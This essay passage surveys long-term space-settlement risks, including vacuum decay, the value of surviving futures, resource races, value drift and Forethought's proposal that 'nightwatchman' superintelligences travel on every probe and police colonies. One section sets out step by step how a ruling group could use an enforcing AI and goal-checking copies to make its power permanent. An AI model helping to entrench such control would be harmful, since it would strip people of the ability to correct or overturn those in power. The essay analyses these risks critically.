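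The same physics applies to every settlement, so these estimates also limit the total risk. If the essay is right, the risk from deliberate vacuum decay would approach 25% as settlements multiplied, but never exceed it.

Stone doubted that a galactic civilisation could find out whether anyone could trigger decay. *Destroying the universe* is more hopeful about parts of the problem. Theorists should be able to settle whether black holes speed up decay, and closer analysis could show whether anyone could assemble the Higgs bosons. An upgraded LHC may provide better measurements of the top quark in the early 2030s. A superintelligence might do the theoretical work long before anyone settled another star. But the essay sees little prospect of learning soon whether the Standard Model holds at energies up to 10¹⁰ GeV, and even less of understanding quantum gravity well enough to rule out other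 kinds of decay.

### How much would survive

An appendix to *Destroying the universe* estimates how much of a civilisation could escape vacuum decay because the universe is expanding. It models a civilisation that spreads through the limited region that light leaving our galaxy today can ever reach.

The model measures distance on a scale that expands with the universe, and sets the farthest distance light can reach to 1. Settlers travel outward at the speed of light, and in some galaxies they trigger decay as soon as they arrive. Each decay creates a bubble that also grows at the speed of light. A bubble that starts at distance x from home can therefore spread only 1 − x farther before the expansion of the universe stops it from reaching anything new.

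A trigger destroys a given galaxy if the distance from home to the trigger, plus the distance from the trigger to that galaxy, is no more than 1. The places where such a trigger could occur form an ellipsoid, with our galaxy at one focus and the threatened galaxy at the other. If the threatened galaxy is at distance d, the ellipsoid fills (1 − d²)/8 of the whole region. If k is the expected number of triggers in the region, and they occur at random, the galaxy survives with probability

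e^(−k(1 − d²)/8)

Averaging this over the whole region gives the share of galaxies that survive. When k is large, nearly all the survivors are close to the edge, where 1 − d² is about 2(1 − d) and the survival probability is about e^(−k(1 − d)/4). The number of survivors is then about the number of galaxies in an outer shell of thickness 4/k. In a sphere of radius 1, a thin outer shell's share of the volume is about three times its thickness, so the surviving share is about 12/k.

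| Expected triggers (k) | Chance that our galaxy survives | Chance at 99% of the maximum distance | Share of all galaxies that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 10 | 29% | 98% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0004% | 78% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 8% | 1.2% |

If the settlers could reach ten billion galaxies, there would be a thousand triggers, as in the last row, even if only one galaxy in ten million ever caused a decay. Those decays would destroy about 99% of everything the civilisation had settled.

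The model is optimistic because it assumes that settlers travel at the speed of light, which no ship can do. If the settlers are too slow, bubbles from behind can overtake even the most distant of them, and the surviving share falls exponentially as k increases instead of in proportion to 1/k. A delay between settling a galaxy and triggering decay gives them a little leeway. If the delay were 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, they would still have to travel at more than 99.999% of light speed to stay ahead.

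## Futures that survive and still go wrong

A civilisation could avoid vacuum decay and every other disaster that spreads, and still waste most of its future. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity may stand to lose more this way than through extinction.

### Survival times value

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as a product:

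expected value = S × F

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, distinguish two factors, "Surviving" (S) and "Flourishing" (F). S is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future worth roughly nothing, such as extinction or a permanent loss of power to AI. F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

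Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's view. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Even raising F to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

| S | F | Gain if survival were certain | Gain if surviving futures were the best feasible | Ratio |
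|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), so F has more room to improve whenever it is lower than S. Someone who put S at 80% and F at 90% would conclude that S has more room to improve. Room for improvement is only part of the case, because people may be unable to change F much. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against the approach.

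The two factors are probably linked. MacAskill points out that a world in need of saving from extinction is more likely than most to be uncoordinated or badly directed. A civilisation that only just survived its intelligence explosion might therefore have a worse future than one that was never in danger. This supports Ford's suggestion that survivors may still face a serious test.

### How a good future could fall short

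Ten percent seems a very low value for F. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are alive at any time, free to live as they like, with no war and very little animal suffering. Someone who valued this future at 10% would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Most people would presumably refuse the gamble.

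MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that our intuitions are poor at large scales. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A civilisation could also make a serious moral mistake without noticing, such as being wrong about which digital minds matter or about whether a good life consists of pleasure, achievement or something else.

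They use a toy model to show how one mistake could spoil everything else. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others scores about 0.48, so the average future is worth about 6.5% as much.

This result depends on multiplying the factors and on treating them as independent. If value were the average of the factors instead of their product, the average future would score 0.5. And a civilisation that got four things right would probably be more likely to get the fifth right too. If all five factors rose and fell together, the average product would be about 0.17. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill's own estimate of F has moved from less than 1% to nearly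 10%, and then to between 5% and 10%, so it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

### A race for resources

If nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars, each one goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how independent colonies with varied values would behave in these conditions. Each colony builds up local resources and then launches "seeds", most of which fail on the way. The number of new colonies it can expect to found is

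G = N/A

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive.

If G is above 1 at the frontier, colonists have seeds to spare. Some could leave earlier with fewer seeds, or send their seeds farther, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1. At that point, if only one seed in a million survives, each frontier colony launches a million seeds to found one new colony. Colonists who use any resources for art, comfort or their neighbours fall behind, so the frontier ends up occupied by those who care most about speed, even if few did at the start.

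Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Some of the damage is permanent, because nobody can recover energy already used to launch seeds. Colonists who fall behind may also keep the frontier's values and prefer to chase it rather than build anything lasting. But slower settlers with other values could still use the remaining resources. Hanson acknowledges that the model mostly leaves out such settlers, as well as the possibility of colonies agreeing on property rights. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of grasping and sustainable "personalities" among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

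The race might also end too soon to change anyone's values much. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that travelled straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations. Settlers who wanted to create happy lives could also expand at full speed and turn to that aim once no unclaimed stars were left. If carrying the instructions for this slowed their probes by one part in a billion, they would be only ten light years behind after a journey of ten billion light years. But they would have to keep their aims intact for billions of years.

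In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi does not define such a future as bad, because competition is not always harmful. The paper gives the rise of farming as a precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Yet farming eventually made modern medicine possible, and few people today would go back.

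Assadi also distinguishes competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as elections or markets, from competition that nobody controls. Companies that compete for customers usually have to offer something people want, but Hanson's frontier colonists only have to be fast, so the farming example is only partly reassuring.

Assadi thinks a world government, strong agreements between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future. If each had a 50% chance of existing, given that the earlier ones did not, there would be a 12.5% chance that none of them existed.

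### Values that drift apart

Settlements light years apart would probably come to hold different values even if they all began with the same ones. People die, their successors disagree with them, and each settlement faces its own conditions. If each settlement's values moved one random step per generation, the typical difference between two settlements' values would grow with the square root of the number of generations. After 10,000 generations it would be a hundred times what it was after one.

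Careful thought might not bring people's moral views together. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same place and go ten metres in any direction are still close to each other, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

Competition could also push all the settlements in the same bad direction. Assadi describes digital minds that gradually evolve to be better at their jobs and lose whatever does not help them work. Bostrom suggests that, in an extreme case, they might lose consciousness. Such a civilisation could be productive and technologically advanced, but no one in it could enjoy the results.

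Because drift continues, it does not make any set of values permanent, but the settlements might never regain a common aim that could hold them together. A settlement could also stop drifting while its values were bad, if its members fixed their own beliefs like the religious believer described earlier. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that extremists might not be the only people to do this, since communities might press their members to make their hatred of unpopular views unshakeable.

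AI could prevent value drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions or even trillions of years. If an AI's goals did change, its operators could restore an earlier copy. But preserving values this way would also preserve any mistakes in them.

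Drift in a civilisation's values makes its future worse in expectation only if the original values were better than those its settlements end up with. Suppose only one in ten sets of values leads to a good future. If the civilisation picked one set at random and fixed it everywhere, there would be a 10% chance that every settlement turned out well and a 90% chance that none did. If its settlements drifted independently instead, about 10% of them would turn out well. The expected value is the same, but the chance that every settlement turns out badly is much lower.

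### Power held permanently by a few

An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into overwhelming power, because the leader's AI would also be the fastest at improving itself. Expanding into space could have the same effect. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without a war. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use that lead to keep rivals out of space.

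Past regimes ended because rulers died, later generations disagreed with them, rivals defeated them or new technology upset their plans. *Persistent Path-Dependence* explains how a ruling group could remove all these causes. It would begin with a constitution of its choice, and then:

1. train an AI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it;
2. give that AI control over the police and the military;
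3. store copies of it in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all;
4. use the original copy to check that later versions had kept the same goals.

The rulers might live indefinitely or leave power to AI copies of themselves. They would not even need to spy on their subjects if they could design new people or digital minds who approved of the regime.

They also wouldn't need all of this at the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. As with the risk from many settlements, whether the government lasts depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% in each period, the government has only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and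 halves with each new period, the government has an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

A dictator could still choose to give up power, and rivals might intervene while the regime was young. Later, outsiders might be unable to help. The analysis of war in space tentatively suggests that star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If so, a cruel regime would be as safe from its neighbours as a peaceful one. This defensive advantage would protect settlements from conquest and free them from the pressure to compete, but it could also make tyranny permanent.

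### Suffering on a vast scale

Forethought warns that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Suffering on a vast scale could also begin without anyone wishing to cause it, if the owners of digital minds found it profitable to mistreat them or didn't believe they could suffer.

Mistreatment could last because its victims had no way to object. According to Forethought, groups that suffered discrimination or cruelty won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them every day. Digital minds might be even worse placed, since their designers could make them unable to complain.

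Threats could also make the future go wrong. Someone who cared nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who did care handed over their resources. If they refused, carrying out the threat would make later threats more credible.

Even a small amount of suffering could outweigh a great deal of happiness. Suppose 1% of a civilisation's resources cause suffering, and this suffering counts 100 times as much as the happiness the same resources could have produced. The suffering would slightly outweigh the happiness from the other 99%. F would then be negative, so a greater chance of survival would lower the expected value of the future.

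The limit is far stricter on some views that cap how much good things can add to the value of the future and separately cap how much bad things can subtract. Once a civilisation is close to the cap on good, more happiness adds almost nothing, but more suffering still subtracts value. Forethought calculates that, on a natural version of such a view, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends would lose at least half the value of the best feasible future.

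People who care about the victims could pay others to treat them better, and in a very rich civilisation this might cost little. That would stop the suffering but not undo what had already happened. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* defends settling space and rejects Phil Torres's picture of settlements in constant conflict as largely flawed, but it agrees that any plan for humanity's future in space should consider the risk of suffering.

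### Whether these are failures of maturity

The resource race is clearly a failure of civilisational maturity. It can happen even if nearly everyone has good aims, because they fail to make an agreement or to restrain the few who break it. Mistreating digital minds is a failure to deal fairly with others, though it could also be an honest mistake about who is conscious.

Drift is less clearly a failure. Settlements could all be wise, honest and peaceful and still come to want different things. None would have failed at anything unless they had promised to stay alike.

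Permanent tyranny is the most awkward case because a tyranny might excel at two of the four abilities that maturity requires, keeping its commitments for millions of years and restraining its members perfectly. These strengths would make its bad aims hard to correct. Restraint can also do more harm than good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes every later century 5% less valuable. Expected value falls from 99% to 95% of the value of a safe and free world.

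Maturity must therefore mean having all four abilities, and having more of one does not always help. But a common-sense utopia might have all four and still fall far short of the best feasible future because it stayed small, and it seems odd to call such a civilisation immature. None of the four mechanisms necessarily stops a civilisation from expanding, so on their own they are filters only in the loose sense.

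### Whether later generations would put things right

Our descendants will know more than we do, and may have superintelligent advisers. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time, in which case we would only need to make sure they survived. MacAskill and Guive Assadi reply in *Beyond Existential Risk* that an immortal dictator might discover what was good and not care, or choose not to find out, to avoid having to change.

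Wealth might make people more generous, since those who can already afford everything they want have little other use for the rest. But Forethought finds little sign of this so far. Billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Some selfish desires may also never be satisfied, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

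Past moral progress is weak evidence, too, that such progress will continue. We judge the past by values we inherited from it, so history was bound to look like progress towards them. The abolition of slavery still seems like real progress to nearly everyone, but the same process may not work for beings who cannot speak for themselves.

MacAskill proposes that we aim for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and people can still change course. This would leave our descendants to choose their own future. If they are wiser than us, that is a reason to leave them free to act on their wisdom. A permanent regime would take that freedom away and could design later generations to approve of its rule.

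### Failure by whose standard

Judging that a future has failed requires a standard of value, and people disagree about which one to use. MacAskill replies that the argument doesn't require objective moral truths. Someone who rejects them can instead ask whether the future would match the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

With that reply, almost anyone can use the argument, but F then depends on their values. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would see a civilisation that never left the solar system as an almost total loss. Some environmentalists might see settling other stars as a catastrophe and prefer to leave most of the universe as a nature reserve. No future could completely satisfy both, although they could compromise by dividing the galaxies.

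MacAskill and Assadi admit that their own intuitions favour a less demanding standard. They would not give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. By that standard, F might be much higher than 10%, and missing the best feasible future would matter far less. But a future in which a tyrant ruled for ever, or vast numbers of digital minds lived in misery, would still be a terrible failure.

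## Governing settlements that are light years apart

A single settlement could start a race for resources, torture digital minds or trigger vacuum decay, even if all the others behaved well. On Earth, governments restrain people who would do great harm largely by threatening to punish them. That would rarely work between stars, because news of a crime and any response to it could travel no faster than light.

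### Why punishment comes too late

Suppose a settlement conquers its neighbour, and the nearest force able to respond is 1,000 light years away. That force hears about the conquest 1,000 years later and needs more than another 1,000 years to arrive, so the conquerors have at least 2,000 years to prepare. They would then be the ones defending, so they would also have the advantage if war in space favours defenders.

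It may also be unclear who should respond. Forethought expects that settlements near the aggressor would prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the burden of punishment to others. Even news of the aggression could take millions of years to travel between galaxies.

Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, the time a ship needed to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to even the nearest star takes more than four years. The settlers who arrive may also not be the people who agreed to the rules. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) discusses proposed "worldships", on which several generations would live and die during the journey, and which would need effective management throughout to achieve what their founders intended.

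Honest trade would suffer as well. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some resources to creating happiness, which Andy in the Andromeda galaxy cares about. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl may look the same as one running anything else. Even if Earl could tell the difference, Andy could cheat from the first day, and Earl would still devote resources to happiness for about two million years before he found out.

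### Stone's requirements

If punishment comes too late, someone has to prevent the worst crimes on the spot. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone lists six things that a system of government would need in order to do this:

1. It spreads ahead of civilisation, or at least along with it.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galactic disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
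4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing them.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of their government.

Stone says that the third, fourth and fifth requirements "basically describe God", and suggests that people may have to create a superintelligence before settling other stars. The third looks hardest to meet, because it includes dangers that nobody has discovered yet. The sixth could amount to conquest if the aliens did not want to be governed.

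Preventing suffering is on the list partly because someone might start a galactic disaster to end suffering. Stone even considers a "back door" that would allow such a disaster if the system failed to prevent suffering on a galactic scale. But anyone who wanted to destroy the galaxy for another reason would try to open it too, so a back door would be hard to reconcile with the second requirement.

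Stone acknowledged that all this sounded authoritarian, and returned to the problem in February 2026 to look for alternatives. In Stone's analysis, a galactic disaster seems inevitable only if the actors in space are numerous, decide independently, and have the power to cause one. Removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the danger.

| Condition | Ways to remove it | Main difficulty |
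|---|---|---|
| Powerful | Limit the resources each settlement may own | Someone has to enforce the limit |
| Independent | Put the same AI in charge of every star system | One mistake could affect them all |
| Numerous | Stay at home, or send only machines that gather resources | People give up settling most of the universe |

A limit on resources would help only against disasters that need a great deal of energy or matter. If triggering vacuum decay required engineering on the scale of a galaxy, limiting each settlement to one star would prevent it. The limit would do little against a self-replicating probe, which can start small. Settlements could enforce the limit on one another, but a few might ignore it and pool their resources.

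A civilisation that stays at home could still grow in some ways. Its people could live in digital worlds run by machines, with no way of affecting anything outside. Whether this would be a good future depends on whether digital minds can be conscious, and Stone thinks they can.

No enforcement would be necessary if every settlement concluded independently that it should not destroy the others, even if they agreed about nothing else. Stone considers this possibility one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed, but with enough settlements, even one exception in a billion would be too many. Stone does not favour any one plan and thinks aligning AI is more useful work for now, since a superintelligence would probably replace any plan people made today.

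### The nightwatchman proposal

Forethought's proposal, published in August 2026, develops a passing suggestion in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out the month before. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and it is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement covers how to divide and govern space afterwards. It suggests that one way to enforce property rights would be to require every probe sent to colonise another star system to carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence that stopped the colony from seizing others' resources.

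Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that discussing which kind of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

The idea has several earlier sources. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar role for a superintelligence on Earth, and notes that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had much the same idea in 2022. Forethought also credits a forum comment by Avi Parrack, who suggested that a strong enough science of intelligence would let people build enforcers that were very capable but verifiably restrained.

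Forethought's version would enforce three prohibitions. Nobody may seize others' resources or waste them in a race, nobody may destroy the universe, and nobody may create astronomical suffering. It would work as follows:

1. Before the first launches, people agree on the rules and on the nightwatchman's design.
2. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman. Probes that are very slow or cannot replicate might be exempt.
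3. When a probe founds a colony, its nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over everyone there. It monitors large-scale industry, and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
4. The colony may send out probes of its own only if each carries a copy of the nightwatchman.

Settlers could otherwise govern themselves however they liked. They could choose to have nightwatchmen enforce their contracts, so Earl's nightwatchman would have to trust only the nightwatchman in Andromeda, not Andy. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

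The nightwatchmen would not need constant contact with one another. A commenter in *Probability of s-risk*, discussing a similar system with Stone, compares the copies to ants in a colony. Each would act alone nearly all the time, but their shared values and agreed procedures would still let them respond jointly to a threat such as an invasion of hostile probes.

Timing matters more for the nightwatchmen than for most laws. If people sent probes first and nightwatchmen later, rogue settlers might outrun the nightwatchman sent after them, or be strong enough to defeat it when it arrived. Stone hopes that faster ships could catch up with early settlers, but this would be much less likely if the first probes already travelled at close to the speed of light.

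### Updating the rules and switching off

The nightwatchmen would accept changes to their rules from "legitimate authorities". For example, people might vote to add a prohibition, or scientists who discover a new way to destroy the universe might warn every nightwatchman.

These updates would be very slow. If a government at the centre of the Galaxy held a vote, the announcement could take 50,000 years to reach the outer settlements, their votes another 50,000 years to return, and the result 50,000 more to reach them. A warning about a dangerous discovery would need only one of those journeys, but someone in a distant settlement might make the same discovery before it arrived. Forethought doesn't expect many such warnings, because it thinks scientists will have settled most of the relevant physics before anyone leaves the solar system. Eventually the expansion of the universe will put the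 most distant settlements beyond the reach of any message from home.

That separation would also allow the nightwatchmen to switch themselves off. Once people had settled every star system they could reach, and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, a disaster in one could not spread to the rest. According to Forethought, on plausible theories of cosmology the vast majority of lives might be lived after that point, and so without a nightwatchman. The share would be larger if civilisation hibernated for billions of years first.

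But by one estimate mentioned earlier, our local group of galaxies would not be cut off from the rest for 100 to 150 billion years. Even then, galaxies within the same group would stay together, so separation would not protect a group from its own most reckless member. Nor would it prevent suffering, which can be terrible even if it doesn't spread.

### What could go wrong with the nightwatchmen

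Forethought wants enforcement to be "100%" reliable, by which it means that the expected number of failures across the whole future should be far below one. Suppose there are 20 billion galaxies with 100 million settlements each, and one nightwatchman per settlement, making 2 × 10¹⁸ nightwatchmen. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each could have only a one in 2 × 10²⁰ chance of failing before it switched off. No existing machine is nearly that reliable. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software could make this level of reliability possible.

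Those figures treat failures as independent, but copies of one design would share its flaws. Forethought suggests using several different designs, but admits that this creates another problem. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw.

| | One design everywhere | A hundred designs, each in 1% of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one design is flawed | 1% | 63% |
| Expected share of star systems with a flawed design | 1% | 1% |
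| Chance that every star system has a flawed design | 1% | Practically zero |

Using different designs in different star systems is better if the danger stays local, since cruelty in 1% of star systems is not as bad as cruelty in all of them. A single design is much safer against vacuum decay, where one failure could destroy every settlement. Another option is to have several designs share each star system, so that a dangerous project would have to get past all of them. But each design would need enough power to stop a project alone, and a flawed one might use that power against the others.

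The rules could also stop moral progress if they are too broad and too hard to change. Forethought considers it fortunate that no past government had the power to make its laws permanent. People will find ways around rules that are too narrow and rewrite rules that are too easy to change.

*AI 2040* proposes bans on slavery and torture, which almost everyone supports, but according to its supplement, working out exactly what the bans cover may take serious thought by a superintelligence. Some commenters on *AI 2040* doubted that such bans would be enough. One worried about handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than centuries of religious war, and expected dogmatic settlers to change their views within a few thousand years. But those settlers might ask their AI to keep them faithful,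 which it could be very good at doing.

Property rights raise a similar problem, because a nightwatchman would protect whatever distribution it started with. The supplement considers giving everyone claims on space and letting them trade those claims, perhaps after a waiting period. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the rich would buy up galaxies from everyone else, much as a few people gained control of Russian industry after the government gave citizens shares in it. Resources might ultimately determine how long a person can live, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The post favours forbidding such sales, or leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations could decide who got it.

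Nightwatchmen would also have to monitor people's activities, perhaps including every large industrial facility in a star system, though Forethought hopes they could ignore most of what individuals do. Surveillance could be lax for minor offences such as avoiding taxes, but would have to be extremely thorough for attempts to trigger vacuum decay. Some people would consider any future under such a system less free, however well it worked.

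Forethought supports nightwatchmen only if someone can prove that they would enforce the agreed rules and nothing else. It would not trust any present government with this kind of surveillance. Without a strong enough guarantee, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal. Launching would then look dangerous with or without nightwatchmen, and its essay does not settle what people should do. One remaining option would be not to launch at all.

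### Hanson's four end points

In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson argues that a substantial part of the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us, and that it consists mainly of the risk of a stable, restrictive world government.

Hanson expects travel, trade and communication to keep merging the world's cultures into one, and governments to keep becoming larger, more centralised and more capable. He argues that this would produce a world government that intervened in more and more of life on moral grounds and became better at suppressing any dissent that might end it. Our civilisation might collapse first, but he expects its successors to follow the same path, even if AIs come to dominate them.

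Hanson sees four places where this could end:

1. Relatively free expeditions settle other stars. The Galaxy soon contains enough different cultures for them to compete and for the more successful ones to spread, which Hanson considers healthy. But Earth may later have to fight the settlers' strange and powerful descendants for control of itself.
2. A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises on Earth in the roughly half a billion years for which it can still support advanced life. Hanson thinks this would be hard to achieve, and that even a full-scale nuclear war today would not be enough.
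3. Expeditions leave, but under such heavy and permanent control from Earth that they can neither challenge it nor develop freely. Hanson thinks this is very unlikely because it "seems crazy hard".
4. A world government becomes so entrenched that it lasts indefinitely, and it never lets anyone leave.

Hanson counts the last three as failures and considers the fourth the most likely of them. Once technological progress had ended, the government would only have to keep its existing powers and would not need to be inventive.

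Forethought's nightwatchman is meant to make something like the third outcome both possible and desirable. A superintelligence on every probe could exert the kind of control that Hanson finds implausible, but Forethought wants it to allow many ways of life and prevent only the worst crimes. Such settlements might also use enough energy to be visible from other galaxies, in which case they would not help explain the silent sky. The fourth outcome stops a civilisation before it starts to expand, so it would help explain the silence and is a candidate for a filter in the strict sense, unlike most of the failures described so far.

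A reader of Hanson's post doubted that any government could keep control for half a billion years. For even a 50% chance, its risk of falling would have to be below about one in seven million per century. If it fell only once every 10,000 years, there would be 50,000 gaps in control over that time. If people launched an expedition in one gap out of a thousand, about fifty expeditions would leave.

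This is a strong objection to a government run by humans, but a weaker one if, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, AI can preserve institutions for millions of years. A single probe would use few of an advanced civilisation's resources, so the government would have to watch everyone able to build and launch one. That would take much the same technology as the nightwatchman, so if people learn to build a nightwatchman that cannot fail, they will also know how to make a government permanent.

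Another reader questioned whether anyone would want to leave, since the journey would be slow, expensive and risky. This objection may hold for ships carrying people, but it is less convincing for small probes, and Hanson's original argument for expansion needed only a few people willing to try.

### Too little coordination and too much

Many people would call a world mature if it were united and peaceful and restrained its most reckless members. Hanson thinks the abilities that such a world needs could also prevent the better outcome, in which people leave for the stars. Better methods of government might help them go if good values guided how those methods were used, or might help an entrenched regime keep everyone at home.

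The two errors can be compared if the value of the future grows with the resources that people use well. On the estimate discussed earlier, there is about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay. If that were the only danger, and someone always triggered decay when it was possible, unrestricted settlement would still have a 75% chance of avoiding it. A permanent ban would be far worse, because it would certainly give up nearly everything beyond the solar system. Nightwatchmen would be better than unrestricted settlement if they prevented decay and had less than a 25% chance of ruining the future themselves.

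The other dangers make unrestricted settlement look worse. A race could waste much of what settlers reached, and some settlements might torture people on an enormous scale. Someone who cared mainly about preventing suffering might prefer the ban, as long as the government enforcing it was not cruel. The ban would also take little from anyone satisfied with a good life for everyone in the solar system.

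One advantage of a ban on launches is that people can lift it later, whereas nobody can recall probes travelling at nearly the speed of light. This favours waiting if people are unsure. But the advantage holds only if the ban can end, and a government powerful enough to stop every launch might also be able to stop anyone from changing its policy.

### Reflection before the first launches

Stone argues for a ban on interstellar travel until people have worked out how to prevent galactic disasters. In the meantime, a reasonably secure civilisation would hold a "long reflection", thinking carefully about its aims before doing anything irreversible. Forethought would also delay launches until people had chosen the nightwatchman's rules, and perhaps until they were close to technological maturity.

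During the delay, researchers could answer questions that matter a great deal to the design. If physicists showed that no disaster could spread between star systems, the nightwatchmen could be much less intrusive. They would still have to deal with cruelty and races for resources, but an occasional failure would no longer destroy everyone. The delay would also leave time to agree on what counts as torture and to test whether the guarantees Forethought wants are possible.

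Thinking alone might miss problems that only appear in practice. A commenter on Forethought's essay suggests giving people ten times as many resources, seeing what happens, and repeating. People would go through at least seven such steps before using their full share of the Sun's energy. This would reveal many failures while everyone was still close enough to correct them. It would be a poorer test of life with thousand-year message delays, unless people were willing to wait thousands of years for the result.

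In physical terms, waiting is cheap. Light that leaves us today can reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away, and each year of delay reduces that distance by roughly one light year. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a delay of t years loses a share of the reachable galaxies of about

3t / (16 billion)

A thousand-year delay would lose about 4,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, or about one in five million. The delay would be worth the loss if it raised the chance of a good future by even a thousandth of a percentage point.

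The risk of disaster at home could matter far more. If a civilisation confined to the solar system had a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each century, a thousand-year delay would carry a risk of about 1%, more than 50,000 times the loss from the galaxies lost by waiting. People could reduce that risk by living throughout the solar system while they waited.

They would also have to keep their agreement. Alexander thinks a treaty could delay AI for decades but not centuries, because such agreements are hard to keep. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, ended in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had undermined it, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A ban on launches would face a similar problem, because one group that broke it could start a race. A commenter in *Probability of s-risk* suggests that once a serious space race had started, a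 long reflection might never again be feasible.

Alexander expects waiting to become much safer once trustworthy AI controls the most dangerous weapons, and would then be willing to wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs advised it. The same AIs could enforce a ban on launches. But AI enforcement would also remove the main reason to expect the ban to end, which is that human agreements collapse.

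One safeguard would be to make the ban expire unless people renewed it. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends this for any major new institution, and gives the example of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. A regime that controlled the vote could still renew the ban for ever, so people would have to agree on the expiry date before any government gained that control.

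They could also open space gradually. The supplement to *AI 2040* considers distributing 10% of space's resources at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. Mistakes in the first round would then affect only part of the future, provided the first settlers could not take the remaining resources. Even this plan would therefore need something like a nightwatchman from the start.

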